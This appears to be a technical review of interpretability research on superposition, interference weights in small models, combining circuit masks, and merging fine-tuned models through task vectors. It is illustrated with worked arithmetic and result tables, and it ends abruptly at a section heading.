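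In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) used a counting argument to prove an upper limit on how many pairwise ANDs a network can compute. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute m different ANDs and output them in any order, depending on its weights. There are m! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, roughly m log m. A network with a few layers of n neurons has on the order of n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m can be at most on the order of n²/log n. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to this limit. It computes the ANDs exactly when at most two inputs are present, and its layers can be chained to any depth without accumulating error.

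The quadratic limit agrees with the capacity for small circuits, although the two arguments are very different. But the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family. Shi and colleagues note that a single function from the family may need far fewer neurons.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that all the pairwise ANDs can be read from a sufficiently wide layer even if its weights are random. Reading such a combination from a language model's activations therefore does not show that the model uses it.

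### What trained toy networks do

Researchers have disagreed about whether training produces this kind of sharing even in very small networks. The debate began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), in which Braun and colleagues trained a network of 50 ReLU neurons on 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time. For each input x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x). It reached a lower loss than a network that computes this perfectly for 50 inputs and ignores the ReLU part for the other 50, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should.

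Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found another explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The network carried its inputs in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions that were only nearly perpendicular. Reading one input back therefore picked up a little of all the others, and the neurons could lower the loss by cancelling some of this interference. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without the mixing. The apparent extra computation seems to have been partial correction of interference already in the stream, though the researchers could not fully explain the trained weights.

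Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a different result again in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, where they removed the mixing and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Halving an error divides its square by 4 but its fourth power by 16, so the new loss favours many small errors over a few large ones. The network learned only half of the 100 functions when trained on squared errors, whereas it learned all of them about equally well when trained on fourth powers. The best solution without sharing had a fourth-power loss about 26 times as high as that network's.

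Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output then belonged to the second input. They also built networks by hand with five neurons per input. Rearranging the connections to reduce the overlap between inputs lowered the loss from 1.67 to 1.12 times the trained network's. This supports the idea behind the sharing rule, although their procedure only made large overlaps rarer. Sharing still made the trained network's outputs about 19% too small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, because smaller outputs also leak less into the other 99.

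Training can produce dense connections instead of sparse ones. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the pairwise-AND problem with 100 inputs, usually with three present at once. The neurons' input weights settled near two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, and every neuron contributed to every output. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, by which of the two weights they give each input. Adding the average activations of the groups where the two inputs have equal weights, and subtracting those of the groups where the weights differ, gives a signal only when both inputs are present. Newgas estimates that this dense arrangement is more accurate than the sparse one of Hänni and colleagues when few inputs are present, because each answer averages over more neurons. The networks shared neurons even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own.

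All these trained networks have a single layer of ReLU neurons, so noise cannot return through inactive circuits as it does in the deeper constructions. In preliminary experiments, one of the researchers behind the corrected construction added noise to the inputs of a one-layer network to imitate a later layer. Each circuit then connected to only a few neurons, as the construction requires, which had not happened without the added noise.

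## Do unwanted connections appear in trained models?

In a hand-built network, the designer knows which connections are intended, and any other connection is a side effect. Nobody specifies the intended connections in a trained language model, so to find unwanted ones, researchers have to work out how its features are connected and measure how each connection affects the model's predictions.

Suppose one component writes feature i into the residual stream along a direction wᵢ, and a later component computes feature j by reading the stream along vⱼ. The effective connection from i to j is vⱼ·wᵢ. This is called a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it, and it comes from multiplying the matrices on the path between the two features. Every feature written into the stream has a virtual weight to every feature that a later component reads from it, even if the two are unrelated.

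### Why overlapping features have overlapping connections

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Chris Olah pointed out that when features overlap, the connections between them must overlap too, and called this weight superposition. Suppose a network needs a connection of strength 1 from feature i to feature j. It can store this as a matrix that reads along i's direction and writes along j's. But the same matrix also connects any other pair of features, k and l, with a strength equal to

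(overlap of i and k) × (overlap of j and l).

If both overlaps are 0.3, the side effect is only 0.09. The side effect on a connection from i to l is 0.3, because i overlaps completely with itself. Side effects are therefore strongest on connections that share one end with the intended one.

Side effects from many intended connections add up, and some of these effects help. Prieto and colleagues found that a narrow bottleneck, combined with a training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements in which overlap is useful, because these need smaller weights. The term "interference weight" therefore covers only virtual weights that exist because of superposition and are useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

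### Two definitions and a toy model

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which it would have if the network's features were not squeezed into too few dimensions. The second sets a single virtual weight to zero and measures the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

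The two definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.7, the interference is −0.3 under the first definition, while under the second the whole weight is real because the network does worse without it. The first definition also counts as interference any connection that a larger network would learn but the compressed one does not represent.

One toy network compresses 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, into 20 dimensions and is trained to recover them. Each feature should connect only to itself, so 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights are intended. The other 9,900 cannot all be zero. Because the matrix of virtual weights passes through 20 dimensions, its squared entries must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500 if its diagonal entries are all 1. The diagonal accounts for 100, leaving at least 400 for the other entries, which therefore have a root-mean-square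 size of at least 0.2. The network can lower this minimum only by passing on its features at less than full strength.

Olah and colleagues then trained a second network with a different random seed, which changed its starting weights and training examples. The intended connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the intended connections agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. The researchers had seen a similar pattern in the connections between features and output tokens in two language models.

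In this toy network the intended connections are also the largest, which makes them easy to find. A harder version squeezes 128 features into 16 dimensions, and each output depends on a few randomly chosen inputs. On average about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights are intended. The intended and interference weights overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

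Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reproduced the harder version, but got a consistent match only when they fixed the compressing matrix at random values. They objected to testing connections one at a time, because several may interact when removed together. Instead, they trained a ranking of all the virtual weights and kept only the top-ranked ones. At some cutoffs the trimmed network had a lower loss than the full one, so the discarded connections had been harmful as a group. The original network could not simply have dropped them, because a matrix without them would generally need more than 16 dimensions.

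### A one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a single-layer model they trained on real text, about 98 million tokens of English and computer code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

One advantage of a model this small is that its inputs and outputs are tokens, which need no interpretation. The neurons in its MLP block are harder to interpret because they are polysemantic, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with the 4,096 features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the block using features that are rarely active. They then calculated every virtual weight between the inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the features and the outputs.

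| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to output tokens, directly | 21 million |
| Inputs to MLP features, directly | 21 million |
| MLP features to output tokens | 17 million |
| Inputs to output tokens, through attention heads | 84 million |
| Inputs to MLP features, through attention heads | 84 million |
| Inputs to inputs, setting how much one attends to another | 105 million |

There are about 331 million connections in total, more than a hundred times the number of stored parameters. These connections, together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the model's output exactly.

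Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predicted probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight w that ends at an output token, it is approximately

½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. With w and s both equal to 1, the value is 0.045 if p is 0.1, but about 0.000005 if p is 0.00001.

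Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight that ends at an output token, it is the average of

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw·c,

where c is 1 when that token is the correct one and 0 otherwise. Both measures are in nats. A rise of 0.01 nats in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1% less probability.

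### The token "IN"

The training text includes some academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so c in the helpfulness formula is always 0 for this weight. The remaining term is negative for any positive weight, so removing the connection can only lower the training loss.

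The model still predicts "E" because it adds up contributions from several paths. The direct path, including the effect of position, gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention heads to "ely" and the MLP block to "ATION". "E" doesn't come first in any of them, but it scores fairly well in all three and so has the highest total. The other paths also lower the score of "utions" so much that its connection from "IN" hardly matters. That connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Ranked by effectiveness, the top two are to "T" and "E", both plausible continuations in capitals.

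Large virtual weights can be helpful or misleading. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones helpfully promote Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, however, some of the largest connect to Arabic script. Another feature detects new lines in computer code. Its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text, but the inputs from positions that arrive through the attention heads almost exactly cancel them.

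### How many connections are useful?

Turner and colleagues compared the two measures across the whole model by estimating the helpfulness of 1,111 virtual weights of widely varying effectiveness. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training appears to correct harmful connections that have large effects on the predictions but leave many with small effects in place.

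They then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

For comparison, the intact model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing every token with equal probability would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights first hurt performance much more than removing the least effective first. Performance was much worse with only 1% of the virtual weights left, which is about as many as the original model has parameters. These figures are weak evidence about pruning a model's stored weights, since each stored weight contributes to many virtual ones.

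Effectiveness is only a proxy, and helpfulness could in principle identify more weights to remove. But calculating helpfulness for all 331 million weights would take too much compute, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765. Of these, 47.6% had positive helpfulness and about 13% had no effect, which leaves about 40% with negative helpfulness. The helpful weights' total benefit was about 13 times the harmful weights' total harm. Tens of millions of weights would remain even if only the clearly helpful ones were counted.

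Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. That 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many at once could have different results.

The model therefore remains dense when described by connections between tokens and transcoder features. But it did not necessarily learn 150 million separate useful connections. Most effects are tiny and lie almost symmetrically around zero, so a side effect could easily be slightly helpful by chance. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would give a simpler description. For example, grouping tokens by language or part of speech might replace many separate connections with one.

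### How far the evidence goes

The connection from "IN" to "utions" is strong evidence that a trained language model can contain a large, harmful connection. It links two tokens, so it can't be an artefact of badly extracted features. Findings about the MLP block are less certain because some of the transcoder's features are polysemantic. The four attention heads probably also mix several functions.

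It is harder to show that superposition caused a particular connection. Turner and colleagues argue that nothing would make the weight to "utions" large if training could adjust the virtual weights directly, but they did not train such a model for comparison. The loss was also still falling when training stopped, so further training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

The model is also far smaller than those people use, and has only one layer and no normalisation. In larger models, researchers have found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Interference would produce this pattern, but the connections could still be useful. A strong negative connection, for example, may keep the second feature inactive when the first is active. Measuring helpfulness could settle such cases, but the number of virtual weights grows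 with the square of the number of features, and large models may have millions of features.

### When a harmless connection starts to matter

Some connections do no harm only because their two ends are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, proposed a measure that makes this explicit for pairs of overlapping features. Their "effective interference" is

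I = ρ × π × M,

where ρ is the overlap between the two feature directions, π is how often both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. If the features never occur together, π is 0 and so is the effective interference, however large the overlap.

They applied this measure to sparse autoencoders trained on activations from a small Pythia model. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary increased, while effective interference fell from its peak. This fits their theory that training reduces overlap mainly between features that are active together. But the measure describes how features combine in an autoencoder's reconstruction, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the language model makes worse predictions.

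If language models behave similarly, adding a component could make a harmless connection harmful. This is an inference, because neither Turner and colleagues nor Costa and Tolooshams joined circuits. In the earlier example, the neuron with a threshold of 0.4 output zero when it received an unwanted input of 0.3. If a new circuit contributes another 0.3 on the same inputs, the neuron outputs 0.2, although neither connection alone would cause an error.

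A new component could have a similar effect on "utions". If it raised the token's probability after "IN" from 0.00001 to 0.01, the connection would become about a thousand times as effective with no change in its weight. Turner and colleagues removed 70% of virtual weights with little effect on how the original model handled ordinary text, but some of those weights could matter in a model whose components are active in new combinations.

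## What happens when circuits found in one model are joined?

Researchers can test whether two circuits in a trained model interfere with each other by running them together with the rest of the model switched off. In some experiments the joined circuits lose almost no performance, but in others one of them stops working.

### Masks and unions

A mask stores a circuit as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each part to keep. A weight mask has an entry for every weight, and multiplying the weights by the mask sets the unwanted weights to zero. An edge mask has an entry for every connection between two components. Removing the edge between an attention head and a later MLP block deletes the head's output from the sum that the block takes as input, but other components still receive that output.

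A model has far too many possible masks to try them all. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, gave each mask entry an adjustable score and trained the scores while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training rewarded masks that reproduced the model's answers, left the removed parts unable to do the task, and kept few parts. The paper calls a circuit a "sheaf" if it still works when everything outside it is set to zero.

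The union of two masks keeps every part that either mask keeps. For circuit A, this switches on the parts that only circuit B uses, which the search for A's mask had turned off. Parts outside both circuits stay off.

The union of circuits A and B can make an error that neither A nor the full model makes. Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of three earlier components, which are 1, 0.4 and −0.4 on some input. In the full model, the last two cancel and the neuron receives 1. It also receives 1 in circuit A, which keeps only the first component. If circuit B keeps the second component but not the third, the neuron receives 1.4 in the union.

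The full model contains both circuits and differs from their union only in the parts that both masks leave out. If the full model does both tasks well and the union doesn't, some of those missing parts must have mattered. They might have cancelled interference between overlapping features, as the correcting neuron did in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. But the example above also works if all three parts write the same feature, so a failed union doesn't by itself point to superposition.

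### String edits in a small transformer

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) joined circuits for operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" adds a second copy of the last symbol, and "repeat" outputs the whole string twice. "Swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten such operations, and its accuracy on them ranged from 83% to 100%. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, only to check their search method, although Yu and colleagues later described the work as limited to toy models built with Tracr.

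The masks cover the outputs of individual neurons. Each neuron outside a circuit is replaced with its average activation on that circuit's task. The order in which two circuits are joined matters because neurons outside both take their averages from the first circuit's task. Joining "repeat" with "reverse" therefore gives a different network from joining "reverse" with "repeat". If the neurons outside both circuits were set to zero instead, the two networks would be identical.

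| Circuits joined | Task tested | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| repeat, reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap, reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap, repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap, repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse, echo | reverse | 96% | 1% | 80% |
| reverse, echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

The union of the "repeat" and "reverse" circuits scores 78% on "echo", a task neither circuit can perform alone. However, it scores only 80% on "copy", down from 90% for the "repeat" circuit alone. Other unions lose abilities almost entirely. Joining "swap" with "repeat" eliminates the ability to perform "repeat", and joining "reverse" with "echo" reduces performance on "echo" from 93% to 6%.

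The full model performs "echo" almost perfectly, so the union recovered an ability that the two masks had removed. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the second circuit's neurons shift the first circuit's activations towards a region where the model performs a third operation. Switching on more neurons of any kind may also restore some of the lost ability. Adding the same number of random neurons to the "repeat" circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

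The averages are a further complication, because an average over "repeat" examples may carry information about which operation to perform. Yu and colleagues found that replacing an edge's value in GPT-2 with its average left it close to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.95, compared with less than 0.6 for random replacements. This is one reason they set everything outside a circuit to zero.

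### Grammar circuits in GPT-2

Under that stricter condition, Yu and colleagues joined pairs of circuits from a set of six in GPT-2 small. Each circuit handles a kind of grammatical agreement, such as preferring "this sketch" to "this sketches". Chance accuracy was 50%. The separate circuits scored between 94.7% and 100%, with an average of 96.8%. The 15 possible unions, each tested on both of its tasks, scored between 80.3% and 100%, with an average of 93.3%.

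The largest loss of accuracy came from joining two circuits, one for the grammatical number of pronouns such as "themselves" and the other for words such as "this" before irregular nouns. Accuracy on the pronoun task fell from 100% to 80.3%, while accuracy on the noun task rose from 95.3% to 100%. Adding one circuit's parts to another can therefore make the other less or more accurate.

These unions are good evidence that parts of a pretrained language model can keep working when other parts are also active. But all six tasks concern agreement, and circuits that share a mechanism should be easier to join than circuits for unrelated tasks.

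*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for a single circuit on data that mixed two tasks, instead of joining two circuits. This circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on both tasks about as well as the circuits found for each task separately. Between 88% and 99% of its edges belonged to at least one of those circuits, so a circuit that looks like a single mechanism may contain two.

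Finding that a joined circuit shares edges with another circuit is weaker evidence than running the joined circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, joined the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division. They compared this union with the circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, and found that the two shared 470 of their 1,000 highest-scoring edges. The two one-step circuits shared 357. Wang and colleagues never ran the union, so the result doesn't show that it could solve the two-step problems. A closer comparison for the 470 would be the number of edges that the two-step circuit shares with each one-step circuit on its own.

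### Thirty-nine circuits from a speech model

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, went well beyond pairs of circuits. In HuBERT, a 12-layer transformer that turns recorded speech into vectors, they found a circuit for detecting each of 15 English vowels and 24 consonants. The recordings were single syllables spoken by 20 people. Each circuit has 144 mask matrices for weights and biases and 49 for edges.

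Wei and colleagues first joined pairs of vowel circuits and tested the result on choosing between the two vowels and "other". The plain union did substantially worse than the separate circuits for every pair. They attribute this to density domination and interference.

Density domination occurs when one mask keeps far more weights than the other. Some of the phoneme circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%. If two masks keep 2% and 18% of a matrix and overlap only by chance, their union keeps about 19.6%. That is 9% more weights than the dense circuit has but nearly ten times as many as the sparse one has, so the union behaves much like the dense circuit. This effect depends on how many weights the masks keep, not on superposition, and could happen even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction.

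To correct it, Wei and colleagues scale each circuit's mask in each matrix by

σᵢ = t/dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the share of entries that circuit i keeps and t is the geometric mean of these shares across the circuits. They limit σᵢ to between 0.05 and 5. In the example, t is √(0.02 × 0.18) = 0.06, so the sparse circuit gets a factor of 3 and the dense one a factor of 1/3. The joined system therefore changes the strength of weights as well as selecting them.

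Wei and colleagues use "interference" to mean that a weight or edge one circuit needs may harm another. This is broader than overlap between feature directions, and would include the neuron that received 1.4 instead of 1. Existing methods for reducing interference when merging fine-tuned weights do not apply, because the masks contain only ones and zeros. Wei and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm that goes through the mask matrices in order from input to output and tries the union of the circuits' masks for each matrix. It keeps the union only if every circuit's F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, stays within 0.02 of its score alone. Otherwise the circuits keep their own masks for that matrix.

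With both corrections, joined pairs performed about as well as separate circuits. Wei and colleagues did not report density scaling without the greedy test, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original loss came from each cause.

### From pairs to a syllable transcriber

Joining more than two circuits requires choosing an order. A linear schedule adds one circuit at a time to a growing group. A balanced schedule joins circuits into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. Each merge requires retesting all the circuits involved, and the balanced schedule needs fewer of these tests. For 15 vowels, it needs 59 circuit tests per matrix, compared with 119 for the linear schedule.

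The CircuitTree structure, for which the paper is named, records which unions passed at each level of this process. If a union of four circuits fails for some matrix, a pair of them whose union passed earlier can still use that union. A circuit that never passed a test for that matrix uses its original mask.

The separate circuits scored 82.3% at identifying which of the 15 vowels a recording contains. The linear schedule reduced this to 77.9%, and the balanced schedule to 81.8%. A third schedule, which always joined the most compatible groups first, reached 82.2%. The same circuits can lose 4.4 points or 0.1 depending on the order in which they are joined, so the loss is not a fixed measure of how much they conflict.

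Wei and colleagues then built a system that transcribes whole syllables. The joined vowel and consonant circuits identify the two sounds, and another circuit determines which comes first. The system was 64.8% accurate, compared with 66.0% when the circuits shared nothing. None of the 39 circuits can transcribe a syllable alone, so the new ability comes from combining their answers. It doesn't depend on merging their masks, since the system works about as well with separate circuits.

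The paper's abstract gives the share of common circuit components as 99.5%, but this figure counts every mask matrix for which at least two circuits share a union. All the circuits share one for only 30.3% of the matrices. In the rest, different circuits can use different masks, and each circuit also has its own scale factors. The system is therefore closer to a collection of partly shared circuits than a single small network that detects every phoneme. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) avoids the problem by combining subnetworks for arithmetic operations without merging their masks.

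The loss is small partly because the greedy test rejects any union that does noticeable harm. The results are still informative, because many unions passed and the syllable system, which the test did not check, lost only 1.2 points.

### Are the masks the model's own circuits?

A mask search can create an ability as well as find one. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), Wei, Dunbar and Penn applied the same search to a version of HuBERT with random, untrained weights. The resulting circuits identified 77.3% of vowels in new recordings, compared with about 7% for guessing. Circuits from the trained model reached 89.2%, so they draw on what HuBERT learned. But they also outscored the full trained model with a simple classifier on top, which reached 79.8%. Choosing which weights to keep is evidently a form of training, and the parts of a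 joined system may not work together the same way inside the full model.

The search can also find many different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits that GPT-2 could use to name the person who receives a present. They penalised the search for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Two of the circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, about as many as expected by chance. Each answers every test prompt correctly with the rest of the model set to zero. A set of 20 such circuits has only 11 edges common to all of them.

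Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way components add their outputs together. There are so many edges that very different subsets can produce nearly the same sum, and a small difference doesn't change the model's answer when that answer scores well above the alternatives. Two masks can therefore share almost no edges and still do the same job. This also means a union might fail because of the particular masks chosen, and other masks for the same two tasks might combine without loss.

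Successful unions are thus evidence of some modularity, though of a looser kind than one fixed circuit per task. They provide little evidence about superposition, because none of these studies measured the angles between the features that the joined circuits use. A good first step would be to measure these angles in the matrices that fail CircuitTree's greedy test. If overlapping directions cause the failures, the two circuits' features should overlap more in those matrices than in the ones that pass, and removing the overlap should make the union work.

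## How do separately trained updates collide when models are merged?

Joining masks only switches parts of one model on or off. Model merging changes the weights, because it adds up what several training runs did to copies of the same base model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the procedure its usual form. The task vector of a fine-tuned model is the difference between its weights and those of the base model,

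τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base),

and merging adds the task vectors to the base model:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …).

Practitioners usually choose the scaling factor λ by testing several values on held-out data. Setting it to 1 divided by the number of models gives a plain average of their weights.

Ilharco and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after fine-tuning it separately on eight image-classification tasks. Merges of two tasks kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest CLIP model they tested reduced accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

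Task vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, and Ilharco and colleagues speculated that this was why adding them did so little harm. The exceptions were vectors for related tasks, such as three digit-recognition tasks.

### Two updates in one layer

A single linear layer is enough to show how updates collide. The layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Suppose fine-tuning on task A adds the matrix u_A v_Aᵀ to W, and fine-tuning on task B adds u_B v_Bᵀ, where all four vectors have length 1. These are rank-one updates, the simplest kind. Task A's update multiplies u_A by the component of x along v_A and adds the result to the layer's output.

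On the input v_A, task A's update alone adds u_A to the layer's output. The merged layer (with λ = 1) adds

u_A + (v_A·v_B) u_B.

A later component that reads along u_A therefore gets

1 + (u_A·u_B)(v_A·v_B)

from the two updates, when it should get 1. The error is a product of two overlaps, as it was for the side effects of virtual weights.

| Input overlap, v_A·v_B | Output overlap, u_A·u_B | Reading along u_A | Unwanted output |
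|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 u_B |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 u_B |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 u_B |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | none |

In the third row, only the inputs overlap. The reading along u_A is correct, but the layer also writes 0.5 u_B, so a component that reads along u_B gets half of task B's signal on an input from task A. If the inputs are perpendicular, as in the last row, the merged layer makes no error on v_A, however much the outputs overlap.

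*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) reports that, in the extreme cases, the measure is 2 if both tasks have learned exactly the same update and 0 if the outputs are opposite.

Real updates are not rank-one, but the singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces σuvᵀ. The u's are perpendicular to one another, as are the v's, and the singular value σ is the size of the piece. The formula then applies to every pair of pieces from different tasks, weighted by their sizes. Often only a few pieces matter. In a small CLIP model, Crisostomi kept 3% of the pieces in each task's update and lost only 1.5% of mean accuracy over 20 tasks. Linear layers also account for most of what fine-tuning adds. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) reports that a model given only the linear-layer part of a task vector performs about as well as the full fine-tuned model.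 The derivation still leaves out nonlinearities and the change in this layer's input when earlier layers are merged.

It also shows why task vectors can interfere even when they are nearly perpendicular. When flattened into vectors, the two rank-one updates have a dot product of (u_A·u_B)(v_A·v_B). This is zero in the third row of the table, but the unwanted output remains. When updates have many rank-one components, positive and negative products can also cancel in the sum. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that task vectors can have a small overall cosine similarity while their largest singular directions overlap substantially.

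### Clashes between individual weights

The first methods for reducing interference treated each weight separately. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, blamed two problems. Small, unimportant changes dilute an important change to the same weight, and changes with opposite signs cancel. Their method has three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
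2. For each weight, choose the sign with the larger total across the models.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign.

Suppose three models change a weight by 0.6, −0.5 and 0.01. A plain average gives about 0.04. TIES removes the 0.01, chooses the positive sign and returns 0.6, so the merged model keeps all of the first model's change and none of the second's.

TIES averaged 76.9% on seven language tasks with T5-large, compared with 73.3% for adding task vectors and 88.8% for the separate models. Yadav and colleagues also merged eleven lightly fine-tuned versions of another model using the signs from joint training on all eleven tasks. This raised the score from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. Good signs evidently help a great deal, but these signs contain information from joint training that is normally unavailable when merging.

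Opposite signs do not always mean that two updates collide. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let

u_A = v_A = (1, 1)/√2 and u_B = v_B = (1, −1)/√2.

The two updates are

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Second row | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

Half of the weights have opposite signs in the two updates, but adding the updates preserves both tasks exactly because the tasks' inputs are perpendicular and so are their outputs. If task A's update is 1% larger, the second and third steps of TIES keep task A's values for both disputed weights. The merged matrix is then almost the same as task A's update, and it adds practically nothing on task B's input. As with polysemantic neurons, a conflict on the coordinate axes doesn't have to mean a conflict between directions.

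Real updates may seldom look like this, and TIES beat plain addition in most of its tests. Its sign election is only part of the reason. On T5-base, leaving out the election lowered performance by 1.4 points, while fixing λ at 1 instead of tuning it lowered performance by 2.5.

DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), drops changes at random. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the rest by ten to preserve the expected size of the update. Dropping 90% had little effect on a single model, whose internal vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. As *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) explains, a standard merging method then combines the thinned task vectors.

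DARE randomly drops some of each model's weight changes before merging. At a 90% drop rate, two models both keep their change to a given weight only 1% of the time, so clashes on individual weights are rare. Collisions between directions remain, because each thinned update still equals the original on average. On input v_A, task B's update therefore contributes (v_A·v_B)u_B on average, plus noise from the random dropping.

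### Separating the directions

Task Singular Vectors, a 2025 method that Crisostomi helped develop, works on directions instead of weights. It splits each task's update to a layer into singular components and keeps the largest 1/T of them, where T is the number of tasks. It then collects the input directions from all tasks, replaces them with the nearest set of perpendicular directions, and does the same for the output directions. It rebuilds the layer's update from these new directions and the original singular values.

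The correction works best for updates that agree. In the rank-one example, an input overlap of 0.5 puts v_A and v_B 60 degrees apart, and the nearest perpendicular pair turns each of them by 15 degrees. If the outputs also overlap by 0.5, they turn in the same way, and the merged layer again maps v_A exactly to u_A. If the outputs were perpendicular, the unwanted signal along u_B falls from 0.5 to 0.26, and the reading along u_A falls slightly, to 0.97. If the outputs overlap by −0.5, the reading improves from 0.75 to 0.87, but the total output error remains about 0.5.

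With eight image tasks and the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, the method reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for adding task vectors and 92.8% for the separate models. Crisostomi also tested its two parts separately, measuring accuracy relative to the separate models:

| Method | Relative accuracy, eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | 76.5% |
| Keeping only the largest pieces | 75.2% |
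| Separating the directions | 82.6% |
| Both | 92.3% |

Discarding part of each update does slight harm on its own, but it makes separating the updates far more effective. In a space with n dimensions, eight full updates can contribute up to 8n directions. Only n directions can be mutually perpendicular, so pushing all 8n towards that arrangement distorts them badly. Keeping an eighth of each update's directions leaves at most n, which can all be perpendicular.

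The accompanying measure of interference multiplies deviations from perpendicularity on the input side by those on the output side. For two rank-one updates, it is therefore zero when only the inputs overlap, even though half of task B's signal leaks out. The merging method still separates the inputs in this case.

### Directions counted several times

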